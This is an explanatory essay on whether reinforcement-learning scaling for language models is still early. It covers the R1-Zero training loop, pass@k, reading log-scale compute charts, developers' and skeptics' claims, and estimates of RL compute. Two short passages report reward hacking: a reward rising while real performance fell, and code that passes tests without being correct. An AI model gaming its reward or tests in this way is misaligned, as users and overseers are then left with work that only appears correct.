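# Is reinforcement learning for language models still early in its scaling? Developers' claims and skeptics' objections

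## Background: how reinforcement learning is added to a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training program scores the attempts using a set rule and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For years, RL was a finishing step that took little computing power and mostly shaped a model's style and behavior. In September 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 kept getting better at mathematics as the company used more computing power for RL.

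Leaders of the large AI laboratories and their critics now disagree about how far that improvement can go. The leaders describe RL as a method at the start of its growth. The critics reply that small increases in spending produced the early gains only because developers had spent almost nothing on RL before, and that this phase is ending. To judge between them, a reader needs to know what happens during RL and how to read one kind of chart.

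### What pretraining supplies

A language model can learn from ordinary text without anyone grading its predictions, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. If a document reads "The capital of France is Paris", the training program can show the model the first five words, check the probability it gave to "Paris", and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise that probability. It then does the same for each token that follows, so a document of 10,000 tokens yields roughly 10,000 corrections.

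The result is a base model, meaning the model before RL. The example below uses DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That text contained a good deal of mathematics and computer code, so the base model could already write plausible solutions to hard problems, though they were usually wrong.

### One problem followed through RL

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of what DeepSeek did next. The company made a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without first showing it worked solutions by people. Suppose this problem from the paper comes up in training: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

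The program places the problem in a prompt that tells the model to reason first and then give its final answer in a marked place. The model writes 16 separate attempts. Each complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. In the rollout that Guo and colleagues print, the model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and then stops to go through the problem again.

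A checking program now compares each final answer with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The checker ignores the reasoning in between. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for laying out its answer correctly, which the arithmetic here leaves aside.)

The training program then compares each rollout with the other 15. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

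advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. To keep each update small, it caps the credit for changing a token's probability and applies a penalty when the model drifts far from a reference copy.

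Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces mistakes in a successful attempt and discourages good steps in a failed one. Training distinguishes useful habits from accidents only over many attempts.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed. RL of this kind therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and it relies heavily on pretraining for the first successes. Guo and colleagues credit the base model's exposure to mathematics and code with supplying the candidate solutions from which RL could select the good ones.

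R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 512 rollouts across 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, though the training did not reward length itself. Words like "wait" and "mistake" became several times more common as the model began rechecking its work. Accuracy jumped at about step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens. So RL partly trained the model to make use of longer answers, which take more compute to produce.

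The recipe dates from January 2025. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, still describes the same basic loop, in which the model receives a question, generates candidate solutions, gets a score of 1 or 0 for each, and is updated.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can assign automatically. The label "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on openly published training methods. Earlier RL for language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answer people would judge better. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

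For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and for a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also used multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether an ordinary written proof was right.

Fixed rules for scoring answers are attractive because they are harder to exploit than a neural network. When DeepSeek trained a language model with a neural reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming contests fell. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that checking programs can be exploited too, because a model can find code that passes the tests without being correct.

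RL is also more practical when attempts are quick to make and easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher, where a single attempt can take minutes. A language model can write thousands of candidate solutions in parallel, and a program can mark them almost immediately. Much office work has no equally quick and easy test of whether the result is good.

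RL gives a model very little information per attempt compared with pretraining. A 10,000-token document supplies a correct answer at every token, while a 10,000-token rollout ends in a single 1 or 0 that doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. Much of the skeptics' case rests on this difference. But RL can reward a method that appears in no document, as long as the answer is correct, whereas pretraining teaches a model to continue existing text. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks RL has much more potential than pretraining to take models past human performance.

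### Counting successes: pass@k

The model's output varies between attempts, so researchers have to specify the number of attempts when they report a score. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is one-attempt accuracy, which researchers usually estimate by averaging over many attempts.

The standard formula comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For one problem, take n attempts of which c are correct. Then

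pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the pool are all wrong. With the 16 attempts above, 4 of them correct, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is about 73% and pass@8 is about 96%. (The obvious shortcut, 1 − 0.75⁴, gives 68% for pass@4. Chen and colleagues warn that it comes out too low on average.) The formula assumes that the attempts are independent samples from the same model on the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because evaluators sometimes break it.

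A high pass@8 is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which of the eight answers is right. But it reflects what a model can solve at least occasionally, so researchers use it to study whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more consistently.

### Three places to spend compute

Compute is the amount of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or GPU-hours (the total hours that specialized chips run). A developer who wants a better model can use more compute in three places.

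Pretraining is the oldest stage of training. The explainer *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* derives a common approximation for its compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

RL compute covers generating the rollouts and updating the model from them. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues report 101,000 GPU-hours.

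Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the number of tokens written. By the same approximation, producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so an answer of 30,000 tokens takes roughly 30 times as much compute as an answer of 1,000 tokens. This compute is needed again for every question, whereas pretraining and RL are one-off expenses that a developer can spread over all its users.

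According to Epoch AI, asking older models such as the original GPT-4 to reason for longer brought sharply diminishing returns, and RL is what made long reasoning worthwhile. RL and inference are separate items in the budget, but RL makes inference more useful, and it can be hard to tell which of them produced a good score.

### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of compute against performance nearly always use a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the value by a fixed amount, usually ten, instead of adding a fixed amount as on an ordinary axis. The values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore equally spaced. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

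Take an invented model whose test score depends on RL compute like this:

| RL compute (units) | Score | Points gained | Extra units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | |
| 10 | 45% | 15 | 9 |
| 100 | 60% | 15 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 15 | 900 |

With compute on a logarithmic axis, these four points form a straight, rising line. This pattern is called log-linear scaling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to the score. On an ordinary axis, the same results rise steeply at first and then almost flatten. Optimists can truthfully say that progress has not slowed from one tenfold increase to the next, and skeptics are also right that the last 15 points took a hundred times as much compute as the first 15.

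The line must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%. Many researchers expect a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is roughly straight in the middle. Four points from the middle cannot show where the curve will begin to level off.

The price of the next step also depends on the cost of a unit, which the line on the chart doesn't show. Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 means buying 9,000 more. That would cost $9 million at $1,000 a unit, a minor expense for a large laboratory, but $900 million at $100,000 a unit.

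Pretraining also has diminishing returns to compute, and developers kept scaling it up for years because the gains were worth the money. A straight line on a logarithmic axis is therefore not an argument against RL by itself. Whether further scaling is worthwhile depends on how steep the line is and how much the next tenfold increase in compute costs.

### The o1 charts of September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The announcement included two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The first plot showed RL compute, which OpenAI called train-time compute, and the second showed inference compute, or test-time compute. In both plots, accuracy rose roughly along a straight line.

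On the 2024 AIME exams, which have 15 problems each, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general-purpose model. Using more inference compute raised o1's score further, to 83% when taking the most common answer among 64 attempts and to 93% when using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts.

OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) reproduces a later version with relative figures, which confirm that each plot covers about a hundredfold range. Neither version gives absolute amounts, so a reader cannot work out how much compute the next tenfold increase would require.

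The plots are also weak evidence because they cover only one model on one contest, and the contest is close to ideal for RL with a checking program because its answers are numbers. OpenAI also gave no token counts. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the rise in the first plot may be due to extra inference compute.

Even so, both sides start from this pair of charts. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) returns to them and presents RL and inference as two ways to improve performance beyond what conventional pretraining gives. Ord, one of the more prominent skeptics, at the University of Oxford, finds the RL line much the shallower of the two and concludes that cheap gains from RL are close to running out. Both sides accept that spending more on RL made o1 better, but they disagree about how much more improvement further spending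 can bring, and at what cost.

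## Establishing what each side claims

In late January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay on US limits on chip exports to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the week before, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia had dropped by about 17%. Amodei wanted to show that R1 did not undermine the case for the limits, so he had to explain how DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at low cost.

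Amodei argued that RL of this kind was new and that every company was still spending little on it. "We are still very early on the scaling curve," he wrote, and "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Companies were now working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. In the meantime, any company with a strong pretrained model could build a good reasoning model on top of it. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as everyone moved up the curve.

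Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, could not tell whether Amodei's dollar figures were estimates for a particular model or just an illustration. He also pointed out that Amodei could only guess at other companies' spending from what he knew of Anthropic's.

### Four claims inside the word "early"

People who say that RL is early may mean any of four things:

- Room to spend: developers have put little compute into RL compared with what they could put in.
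- Steady gains: each tenfold increase in RL compute still adds about as much as the one before.
- Worth the price: the gains justify what they cost.
- Carry-over: the gains extend to tasks that the model did not train on.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a laboratory has spent $1 million on RL and could afford $1 billion. It has plenty of room to scale, but scaling helps little if the next tenfold increase in spending adds 2 points to a test score where the last one added 15. Even if every tenfold increase adds 15 points, the last one may not be worth its $900 million. And if all of the points are on contest mathematics, they don't benefit a law firm that wants help with contracts.

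Amodei's essay says outright that there is room to spend more on RL. He implies that gains will be steady by placing RL on a scaling curve, although his worked example, in which each tenfold increase in cost solves another 20% of coding tasks, is about training in general. He clearly thinks training is worth the price, because he says better models are so valuable that companies put every efficiency saving back into training. He is cautious about whether the gains carry over to other tasks, crediting RL with large improvements on "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding contests, and on reasoning that resembles them.

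### The developers' case moves to steady gains

OpenAI's statements mostly describe the results of increasing RL compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, attributed o3's lead over o1 to more RL. At o3's full launch on April 16, 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* described the same "more compute = better performance" trend in RL that the company had seen in pretraining. OpenAI said it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude. A chart in the launch video showed o3's scores continuing the rise that began with o1, but the presenters didn't explain the compute axis. Epoch AI thinks the axis almost certainly shows RL compute.

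This claim is only about steady gains over a range that OpenAI had already covered. A trend of the same kind as pretraining's need not give the same return on each tenfold increase, because two lines can both rise steadily on a logarithmic axis while one is much steeper. The claim also does not establish how much further the trend will continue or what extending it will cost.

Amodei made a broader claim a year later. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from February 2026, put it to him that pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude, whereas RL had no publicly known scaling law. (The "end of the exponential" in the title refers to how close Amodei thinks AI is to matching human experts, and has nothing to do with RL running out.)

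Amodei replied that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which he calls the "big blob of compute". Under this hypothesis, clever techniques matter much less than a short list of ingredients: compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that can keep scaling. Predicting the next token is one such objective, and he thinks reaching a goal through RL is another. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he said. He cited other companies' published results, in which scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks.

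He gave no figures for those tasks, so the claim rests on his word. "The same scaling" is also ambiguous. It could mean that RL follows a line of the same shape as pretraining's, or that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. His evidence, log-linear gains on contests, supports only the first, weaker reading.

Amodei had also become much more confident that RL training on some tasks improves models on others. He compared RL to the early history of pretraining. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. In his view, RL is going through the same change as it expands from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He told Patel that models already generalize substantially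 from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He still had some doubt about work whose success is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He was almost certain that progress would extend to such work too, but allowed that it might fall short.

Amodei plainly accepts that steady gains on a logarithmic axis can stop being worth the price, a concession the skeptics could well have used. He described an imaginary company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Patel objected that if AI progress is fast, the company should put more than half into training and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that raising the training share to 70% would cost another $20 billion and multiply training compute by only 1.4. If a tenfold increase is worth 15 points, as in the invented chart in the previous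 section, a 1.4-fold increase is worth about 2. Amodei said the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. He was talking about training as a whole, and stressed that these diminishing returns set in after a company is already spending $50 billion a year on it.

Meta published more detail when it released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, on April 8, 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta concedes that large-scale RL is notoriously unstable but claims "smooth, predictable gains" from a rebuilt system. One chart shows log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks. Meta takes the rise in both as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its attempts. A second chart shows accuracy rising on tasks the model had not seen in training.

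The charts have two weaknesses as evidence. Meta plots the gains against training steps instead of FLOP or dollars, but a step uses more compute when the rollouts are longer, and their length varied. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then shortened its reasoning because training penalized thinking time, and then lengthened it again. A line that is straight against steps may therefore bend against compute. Meta also doesn't say how different the unseen tasks were from the training tasks, and new problems of a familiar kind are a much easier test of generalization than a new kind of work.

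Press coverage can also lead readers to confuse claims about RL with claims about pretraining. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim about RL right after its claim to have matched an older model, Llama 4 Maverick, with over ten times less compute. The compute claim is about pretraining, not how efficiently Meta's RL uses compute.

Laboratory heads hold different views. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed combining the strengths of language models with those of systems like AlphaGo, his company's Go-playing program, but did not say how far the combination would scale. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, differs more from Amodei. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that 2026 begins an age of research. He was describing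 the whole field, not forecasting RL in particular, but his view is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main job now is to move further along a known curve.

### The skeptics object to different things

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, after the o3 launch, Josh You argued that the growth of RL compute might slow within a year. He noted that OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. A company can increase RL compute that fast while RL is a small part of its training budget, because it only has to move existing chips from other work. Once RL takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, which he estimated at about fourfold a year.

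Josh You therefore expected compute growth to slow. He thought progress might slow with it, but he did not expect it to stop. He considered it very likely that o3 was below the ceiling in both scale and ability, partly because people inside the companies, who knew what the next models could do, were so confident. The published curves also looked roughly log-linear to him, at least for mathematics and code. His other worries included a shortage of suitable problems, the cost of the experiments behind a successful training run, and whether the gains would extend to less clear-cut kinds of work. He allowed that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed.

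Toby Ord's main objection, in his October 20, 2025 post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, is the cost of scaling RL. He accepts that the gains from RL have been steady so far, but performance rises so slowly with compute that RL needs many more tenfold increases than other uses of compute to deliver the same improvement. He agrees that RL had been good value up to then, but only because it started so small that even huge multiples added little to the total cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the returns to RL might be higher than he estimates.

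Ord also doubts that skills learned through RL carry over to other tasks. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he notes that a long rollout gives the model very little information to learn from. RL has nevertheless produced impressive results in mathematics and software. His best guess is that it works well for teaching a narrow skill in depth and badly for teaching many skills at once. He cites the precedent of DeepMind's game-playing programs, which became far better than people at single Atari games, although training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Earlier GPT models had abilities that their developers had not known about, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. He calls this a hypothesis and grants that the argument from information may be much weaker than it first appears,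 since it only sets an upper limit on what a model could learn from each attempt.

Ord and Amodei both think that language models became general because pretraining covered such a wide range of text. Amodei concludes that RL will generalize too once its tasks are varied enough, but Ord concludes that RL can't easily produce the same generality because each attempt at a task teaches the model so little. Testing RL-trained models on kinds of work that their developers never trained them for would settle the disagreement.

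Patel raised a more basic objection, about how these models learn. He offered it as a paraphrase of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though he said he was not sure Sutton would put it that way. The argument is that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. On this view, the need for them suggests that something is missing, in which case developers are scaling the wrong thing. Patel added his own question, which was why companies are paying to teach models individual office programs in advance if models will soon pick up new skills on the job.

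Amodei answered that the environments are meant to provide variety, and that developers don't expect them to cover every skill, just as they never expected pretraining to cover every sentence. He also argued that the objection isn't specific to RL, since pretraining uses trillions of words, more than any person hears. He agreed that this difference from human learning is a puzzle but guessed that it would not matter. His reply addresses the complaint about RL as opposed to pretraining, but not the wider complaint that both methods learn too slowly.

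### Ord's revised forecast

Ord has changed his forecast, and people who quote him may be quoting either version. In the October post, he wrote that "we may see another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5" if developers scaled RL by a further 10 times, and that this would be the end of cheap RL scaling. In the later preprint, which he dates to November 2025, he allows for "another jump or two" from scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times. He also softened the post's closing line that "we may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence effectively, writing in the preprint that "we may be losing" it. He deposited the preprint in Oxford's research archive in January 2026, without peer review.

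The rest of the argument is nearly the same. According to both versions, RL has become too expensive to scale much further, and scaling it cannot deliver even one more improvement as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. But the change matters when checking the forecast against later models. If RL produced two clear jumps in reasoning after GPT-5, only the first version would look too pessimistic.

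The revision also makes the word "cheap" somewhat harder to justify. If a company uses 10 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL, ten times more RL raises its total from 11 to 20, which is less than double. A hundred times more raises it to 110, ten times the original total. If the company already uses 10 units for each, the same two increases multiply its total by 5.5 and by about 50. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from using equal compute for the two stages. If he was right, the second jump he now allows for would, by his own reasoning, require a large increase in total compute.

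### Where the statements conflict

The table sorts the main statements by the four claims. A dash means that the statement doesn't settle the point.

| Speaker and date | Room to spend | Steady gains | Worth the price | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Yes, a great deal | Implied | Yes | Only to similar reasoning |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | – | Yes, as far as o3 | – | – |
| Josh You, Epoch AI, 2025 | Some, but not many orders of magnitude | Plausible for mathematics and code | – | Unsure |
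| Ord, October–November 2025 | Little at a low price | Yes so far, but shallow | Yes until now, soon no | Doubtful |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | – | Yes, on many tasks | Yes, but less per dollar at very large budgets | Yes, with some doubt about unverifiable work |
| Patel, February 2026 | – | No public scaling law | – | Doubtful |
| Meta, April 2026 | – | Yes, per training step | – | Yes, to unseen tasks |

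This reading resolves several of the apparent contradictions. For example, OpenAI said in April 2025 that more RL compute keeps giving better results, and Ord said six months later that RL scales poorly. Both can be right, because results can keep improving with compute but improve slowly. Ord used OpenAI's o3 chart as evidence.

Amodei's essay and Ord's post are also compatible, though people often set them against each other. In January 2025, Amodei said that companies were spending little on RL because it was new, and that this would soon change. In July, the AI company xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining. By October, Ord thought that the change Amodei predicted had nearly arrived. Amodei's phrase "very early" described how little companies were spending in January 2025, so it isn't evidence of how much they spend now.

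Josh You's forecast of a slowdown is also compatible with Amodei's claim of steady gains. RL compute that grows tenfold every four months goes through three tenfold increases a year, while compute that grows fourfold a year goes through about 0.6 of one. If each tenfold increase still adds 15 points, yearly progress drops from 45 points to 9. A developer could then truthfully report that RL scales as well as ever while its customers see models improve at a fifth of the earlier pace.

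Other pairs of claims do conflict. If Amodei meant in February 2026 that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, his claim contradicts Ord's estimate that RL needs about three times as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. They also disagree about how far RL's gains carry over to other tasks. Amodei says the carry-over is already substantial, while Ord expects the gains to stay close to the tasks that developers choose to train on.

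Ord and Amodei both accept that each further step costs far more than the last. Ord thinks the next few steps will cost more than anyone can sensibly pay, while Amodei expects companies to keep paying until their training budgets reach tens of billions of dollars a year.

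## Estimating how much room is left to spend

How much more a developer can spend on RL depends on how much compute it already uses for RL and how much it could use. Most developers keep their current RL compute secret. Even for DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case, two widely quoted estimates of RL compute relative to pretraining compute differ by a factor of five.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 has two figures

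The larger estimate is Ege Erdil's, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek had not yet said how many rollouts it generated, so Erdil built up the total from its parts:

RL compute = steps × questions per step × rollouts per question × tokens per rollout × parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Erdil estimated about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and he allowed 8 FLOP per parameter, half for generating the token and half for learning from it. He borrowed the batch size, 1,024 questions per step with 64 rollouts each, from an earlier DeepSeek project, and warned that it was his biggest source of uncertainty. Multiplying these figures gives 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time, roughly 20% of what pretraining took.

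*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the smaller estimate, 3.75%. That figure matches 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero divided by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining reported in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). So 3.75% is a share of chip time, while Erdil's 20% is a share of arithmetic operations.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, which is within the range of $0.1 million to $1 million in Amodei's essay. Creating training examples and training R1 brought the total to $294,000.

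DeepSeek later published the batch settings too, and they show that Erdil's estimate was much too high. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 512 rollouts per step, where Erdil had assumed 65,536, so the whole run produced about 5.3 million rollouts instead of his 524 million. With his other assumptions unchanged, his formula now gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. Tripling the length of the rollouts would more than triple the total, to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, because each token takes more compute in a longer rollout, but that is still under 1% of pretraining compute.

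R1-Zero's RL therefore took about 4% as much chip time as pretraining but probably less than 1% as much arithmetic. The chips must have been idle much of the time during RL. Erdil calculated that they ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed during pretraining, but the published hours and rollouts imply roughly 1% to 5% during RL, a range he had considered unrealistic.

There are good reasons for RL to use chips poorly. In pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once, but a rollout has to come out one token at a time, and each token means moving a lot of data through memory for little arithmetic. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, add that some rollouts finish long before others, and that sending the updated parameters to the chips that write the rollouts takes time as well. (This is Dylan Patel,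 not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

GPU-hours are the better unit for judging how much room is left to spend, because developers pay for chips by the hour whether or not the chips are busy. But a developer that doubles the use it gets from its existing chips can double its RL without buying more. Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model keep writing rollouts while training updates its parameters cut idle time and reached nearly the same final performance with less compute.

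### The evidence from other models

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, Erdil's estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% | Guessed batch size |
| R1-Zero, reported | 101,000 GPU-hours | About 4% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek's records |
| R1-Zero, recalculated | 0.6–3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2–1% | Reported batch size, assumed rollout lengths |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Nvidia's hours, assumed chip use |
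| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Reported steps, assumed rollout length |
| o3 | Ten times o1's | Unknown | OpenAI's statement and chart |
| Grok 4 | Unknown | About equal | Chart in xAI's launch video |

The RL compute used for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning is a poor guide to how much a leading model needs. In his May 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You worked out that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed only 90 RL steps and about 460 million tokens. But before RL, Microsoft had trained it on worked solutions, many of them written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia had also trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from R1 before RL. Both companies got part of the benefit of someone else's RL, and their totals don't include the compute used for it.

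The FLOP figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra is also uncertain. You's conversion of Nvidia's chip-hours assumes that the chips ran at 30% of full speed. If they ran at the 1% to 5% that R1-Zero's numbers imply, the true figure is at least six times lower.

This affects a conclusion that You drew about OpenAI. He thought the RL compute behind o1 and o3 was probably not many orders of magnitude below that of the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. This was partly because two less ambitious models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already passed 10²³ FLOP. R1 now appears to have used less than that, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra may have too. OpenAI could still have used far more than either, but the public evidence allows for more room for growth in spring 2025 than he supposed.

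For o3 itself, the only figure available is a ratio, OpenAI's tenfold increase in compute over o1. The increase is in RL compute, according to You, because the launch chart begins with an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored about 25% on AIME. A model with that little training in total could hardly have scored so high. Ord infers another tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5 because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two tests. He assumes that RL compute still substitutes for inference compute at the rate he had estimated from o1 and o3. Better data or a better base model could also have reduced the number of tokens GPT-5 needs.

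xAI's chart is the strongest public sign that RL has caught up with pretraining at any company. It came out with Grok 4 in July 2025 and stacks a bar for RL on a bar for pretraining in successive versions of Grok. For Grok 4 the two are about the same size. Khatri and colleagues read the change from Grok 3 as an increase of about tenfold, like the one from o1 to o3. Only a month earlier, Patel and AJ had written that laboratories generally spent little on RL next to pretraining, so either xAI was unusual or the industry was moving very quickly. A launch slide is thin evidence, and the bars would mean different things in FLOP and in GPU-hours. If they show GPU-hours, RL's share of the arithmetic was probably much less than half.

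Later disclosures from other developers show smaller shares. R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, about 5.5% of its base model's pretraining. With V3.2, in late 2025, DeepSeek raised its post-training compute, which covers both RL and training on worked examples, to more than 10% of pretraining compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, reports 763 GPU-hours for the final RL run, about 3% of the roughly 25,000 used for the main phase of continued pretraining. A small developer in 2026 could thus still be devoting about as small a share of compute to RL as DeepSeek was in January 2025, with plenty of room to increase it at little expense.

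This evidence doesn't establish how much room is left for the companies at the center of the dispute. OpenAI's charts give no totals, and Ord was guessing when he said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

### When RL catches up with the training budget

You's forecast of a slowdown doesn't require an exact figure for any of these companies. Suppose the largest RL run uses 10²⁴ FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest training run of any kind uses 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, RL starts 2 behind. It gains 0.25 a month, and the overall frontier moves ahead by 0.05 a month, so the gap closes at 0.2 a month:

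months to catch up = 2 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 10

At that point both are at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RL can then grow only as fast as the whole budget, so a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four.

The catch-up date is not very sensitive to how much compute RL starts with. Each factor of ten moves it by only five months, so RL starting at 10²² FLOP catches up in 20 months and RL starting at 10²⁵ FLOP in five. The growth rate matters about as much. RL compute closes the original gap in seven months if it grows tenfold every three months, and in 13 if it grows tenfold every five. If RL uses chips less efficiently and gets a fifth as much arithmetic from each GPU-hour, it fills the available chip time at a fifth of the FLOP, three and a half months sooner.

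By October 2026, 17 months after the analysis, RL compute growing at that pace would have caught up from any starting point above about 4 × 10²² FLOP. R1 may have started below that, but o3 was probably above it. The pace is the weak assumption, because it comes from a single pair of OpenAI models released four months apart, and a company can't sustain it without enough tasks and working software. If growth has been slower, more room is left today, but only because developers failed to use it.

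After RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, a developer could keep shifting resources from pretraining to RL, but it would gain little. If a fixed budget is split evenly, moving all of it to RL only doubles RL compute and leaves the developer working from an old base model.

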